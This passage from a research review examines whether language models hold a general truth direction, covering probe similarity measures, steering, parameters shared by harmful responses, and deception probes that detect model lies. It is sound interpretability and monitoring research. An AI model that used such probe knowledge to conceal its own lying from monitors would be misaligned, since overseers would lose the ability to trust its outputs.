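Several papers treat a low cosine similarity between probes as evidence of separate notions of truth. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), for example, the directions for correctness on science, biology and misconception questions had pairwise cosines of at most 0.31 in each of five models. Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets.

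Ying and colleagues object that the ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every coordinate, even though the activations hardly vary along most of them. Their data had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192 coordinates. They weight the similarity by the covariance Σ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

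For example, the probes $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is +0.98, and the two probes would rank almost all activations in the same order.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted how well a probe would transfer with $R^2 = 0.98$, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe that gives similar scores must also do well. The weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't predict performance in a domain without labels.

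It does weaken the argument from perpendicular probes, though. Two probes can look unrelated because their weights differ along coordinates that barely affect the scores. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues report are better evidence for separate notions than the cosines between their probes, because transfer doesn't depend on how one measures an angle.

### Steering with general and specific directions

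Even a direction that transfers everywhere may not affect the model's output. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

On average, domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one.

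Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. But their comparison of general and specific directions isn't quite fair. The test questions were all factual, like most of the datasets behind the specific directions, whereas the general direction was also built from sycophancy data. The specific direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Testing whether specific directions are better overall would require steering the model on questions from every domain.

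### A shared mechanism for harmful responses

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different types of harmful response depend on the same parts of a model, without counting dimensions. For one type of harm at a time, they identified a set of parameters, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, that contributed to harmful responses but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They then disabled these parameters and examined how the model responded to other types of harmful request.

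Prompts that belonged to both categories were excluded to keep the categories separate. Disabling the parameters identified from malware also greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Almost every pair of categories showed this transfer. The parameter sets for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with the set for a trivia task. Disabling random parameters of similar size did not have the same effect.

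Counting dimensions measures how many directions a set of activations or probes needs, but two unrelated mechanisms can each need only one direction. Orgad and colleagues instead tested for a shared mechanism by damaging what the model used for one type of harm and checking whether this also impaired another type. Their conclusion doesn't depend on how many directions harmful requests vary in.

The mechanism the harms share may not be a concept of harm, though. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so the change mainly damaged their ability to produce harmful content. They also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often. The mechanism was most clearly separate from ordinary abilities in models with safety training, so it may partly reflect which topics models have learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues also say the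 parameters are necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour, because the rest of the language model has to work too.

Harm also has components that aren't shared across categories. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, compared harmful and harmless prompts in 11 categories and three models. Unlike Shah and colleagues, who used the same ordinary prompts for every probe, they matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form. They computed the average difference for each category and subtracted the part along a general harm direction.

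When they added what was left to the activations for harmless prompts, the models judged some of those prompts harmful. The effect was strong for hate and adult content, but weak or absent for several other categories. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate component raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of the prompts, so judging a request harmful and refusing it are partly separate as well.

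Park and colleagues added each category component at a layer where it was perpendicular to the general harm direction. In later layers, the component usually moved the activations towards the general direction, and moved them further than random perpendicular directions did. So even truly perpendicular directions at one layer may contribute to the same representation later, which is another reason not to infer separate notions of truth from the angle between two probes.

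### One label with thousands of dimensions

A low dimension doesn't imply one concept, and the reverse inference also fails. Salvatore and colleagues give a counterexample in their study of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They studied the set of images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough.

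| Images in one class | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Images a standard network accepts | 3,072 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Natural photographs, LSUN | 150,528 | About 20 | About 45 |
| Images CLIP accepts | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | At least 3,450 |

CLIP, which matches images to text, has no fixed classes, so the study accepted images that had a high similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Most of these images looked like noise to people. Replacing the phrase with a string of random letters gave about the same dimensions, so the high dimensions don't depend on the text naming a concept.

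These sets consist of input images, not activations, so their dimension estimates aren't directly comparable with those for a layer's activations. Their exact dimension is also less informative than the estimates. If a network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, an image above the threshold stays above it after any small enough change, so every non-empty set has the full 3,072 dimensions. The estimates differ because they depend on how far the set extends in each direction.

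That extent seems to matter. Across 18 networks, those that were harder to fool had lower estimates, though even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. Recognisable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks. The network's confidence in a class is still a single number, so one label can correspond to a one-dimensional output and a set of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

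### What would settle the dispute about truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* gives a reason to expect a general truth direction. It proposes that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model can predict text better if it tracks whether the text so far is true. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

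The benefit of tracking truth may be small. In the paper's simplified setting, it saves at most 1 bit per prediction, when half the sequences are true. If only 2% are false, as in the news articles, it saves about 0.14 bits, and that assumes the statements in a sequence are always true or false together. The paper's small models still learned to distinguish true from false when 99% of their training sequences were true.

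Recent evidence on lying is also mixed. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on one family of models worked on others and across languages, although the structure of the prompts explained part of the transfer. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested whether a direction for what the model knows could separate lies from honest replies with identical wording. The direction separated them in Llama and Mistral, only barely in Qwen, and not in Gemma. Whether a general direction exists may therefore depend on the model.

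The following tests would help to decide between the two views:

| Test | Expected with one general direction | Expected with several notions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on all domains but one, then test it on that one | Nearly as good as the domain's own probe | Close to chance | Poor transfer in Azizian and colleagues, better in Cho and colleagues |
| Use data where truth conflicts with what usually accompanies it | The probe still follows truth | The probe fails or reverses in some domains | Reversals in Jayabahu's game and with negation in early layers |
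| Swap the direction between a true and a false case in a new domain | The model's answer changes | The answer stays the same | No direct test across many domains |
| Remove the direction while the model answers | Answers change in every domain | Answers change only in some | A similar test for harm, using parameters |

Success on the first two tests would show that a direction tracks truth in new settings, but only the last two can show that the model uses it. The swap is more informative than removal, because removing a direction could damage the model in ways unrelated to truth. Researchers would need to learn the direction from some domains, such as facts and fiction, and then use it to change the model's answers about others, such as arithmetic or ethics, without retraining.

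The view that general and specific directions coexist is harder to test, because almost any pattern of transfer is compatible with it. It would gain support if swapping the general direction changed answers in every domain, and if swapping a specific direction afterwards still changed answers, but only in its own domain. If only the specific swaps worked, the general direction would probably be a combination that probes can find but the model doesn't use.
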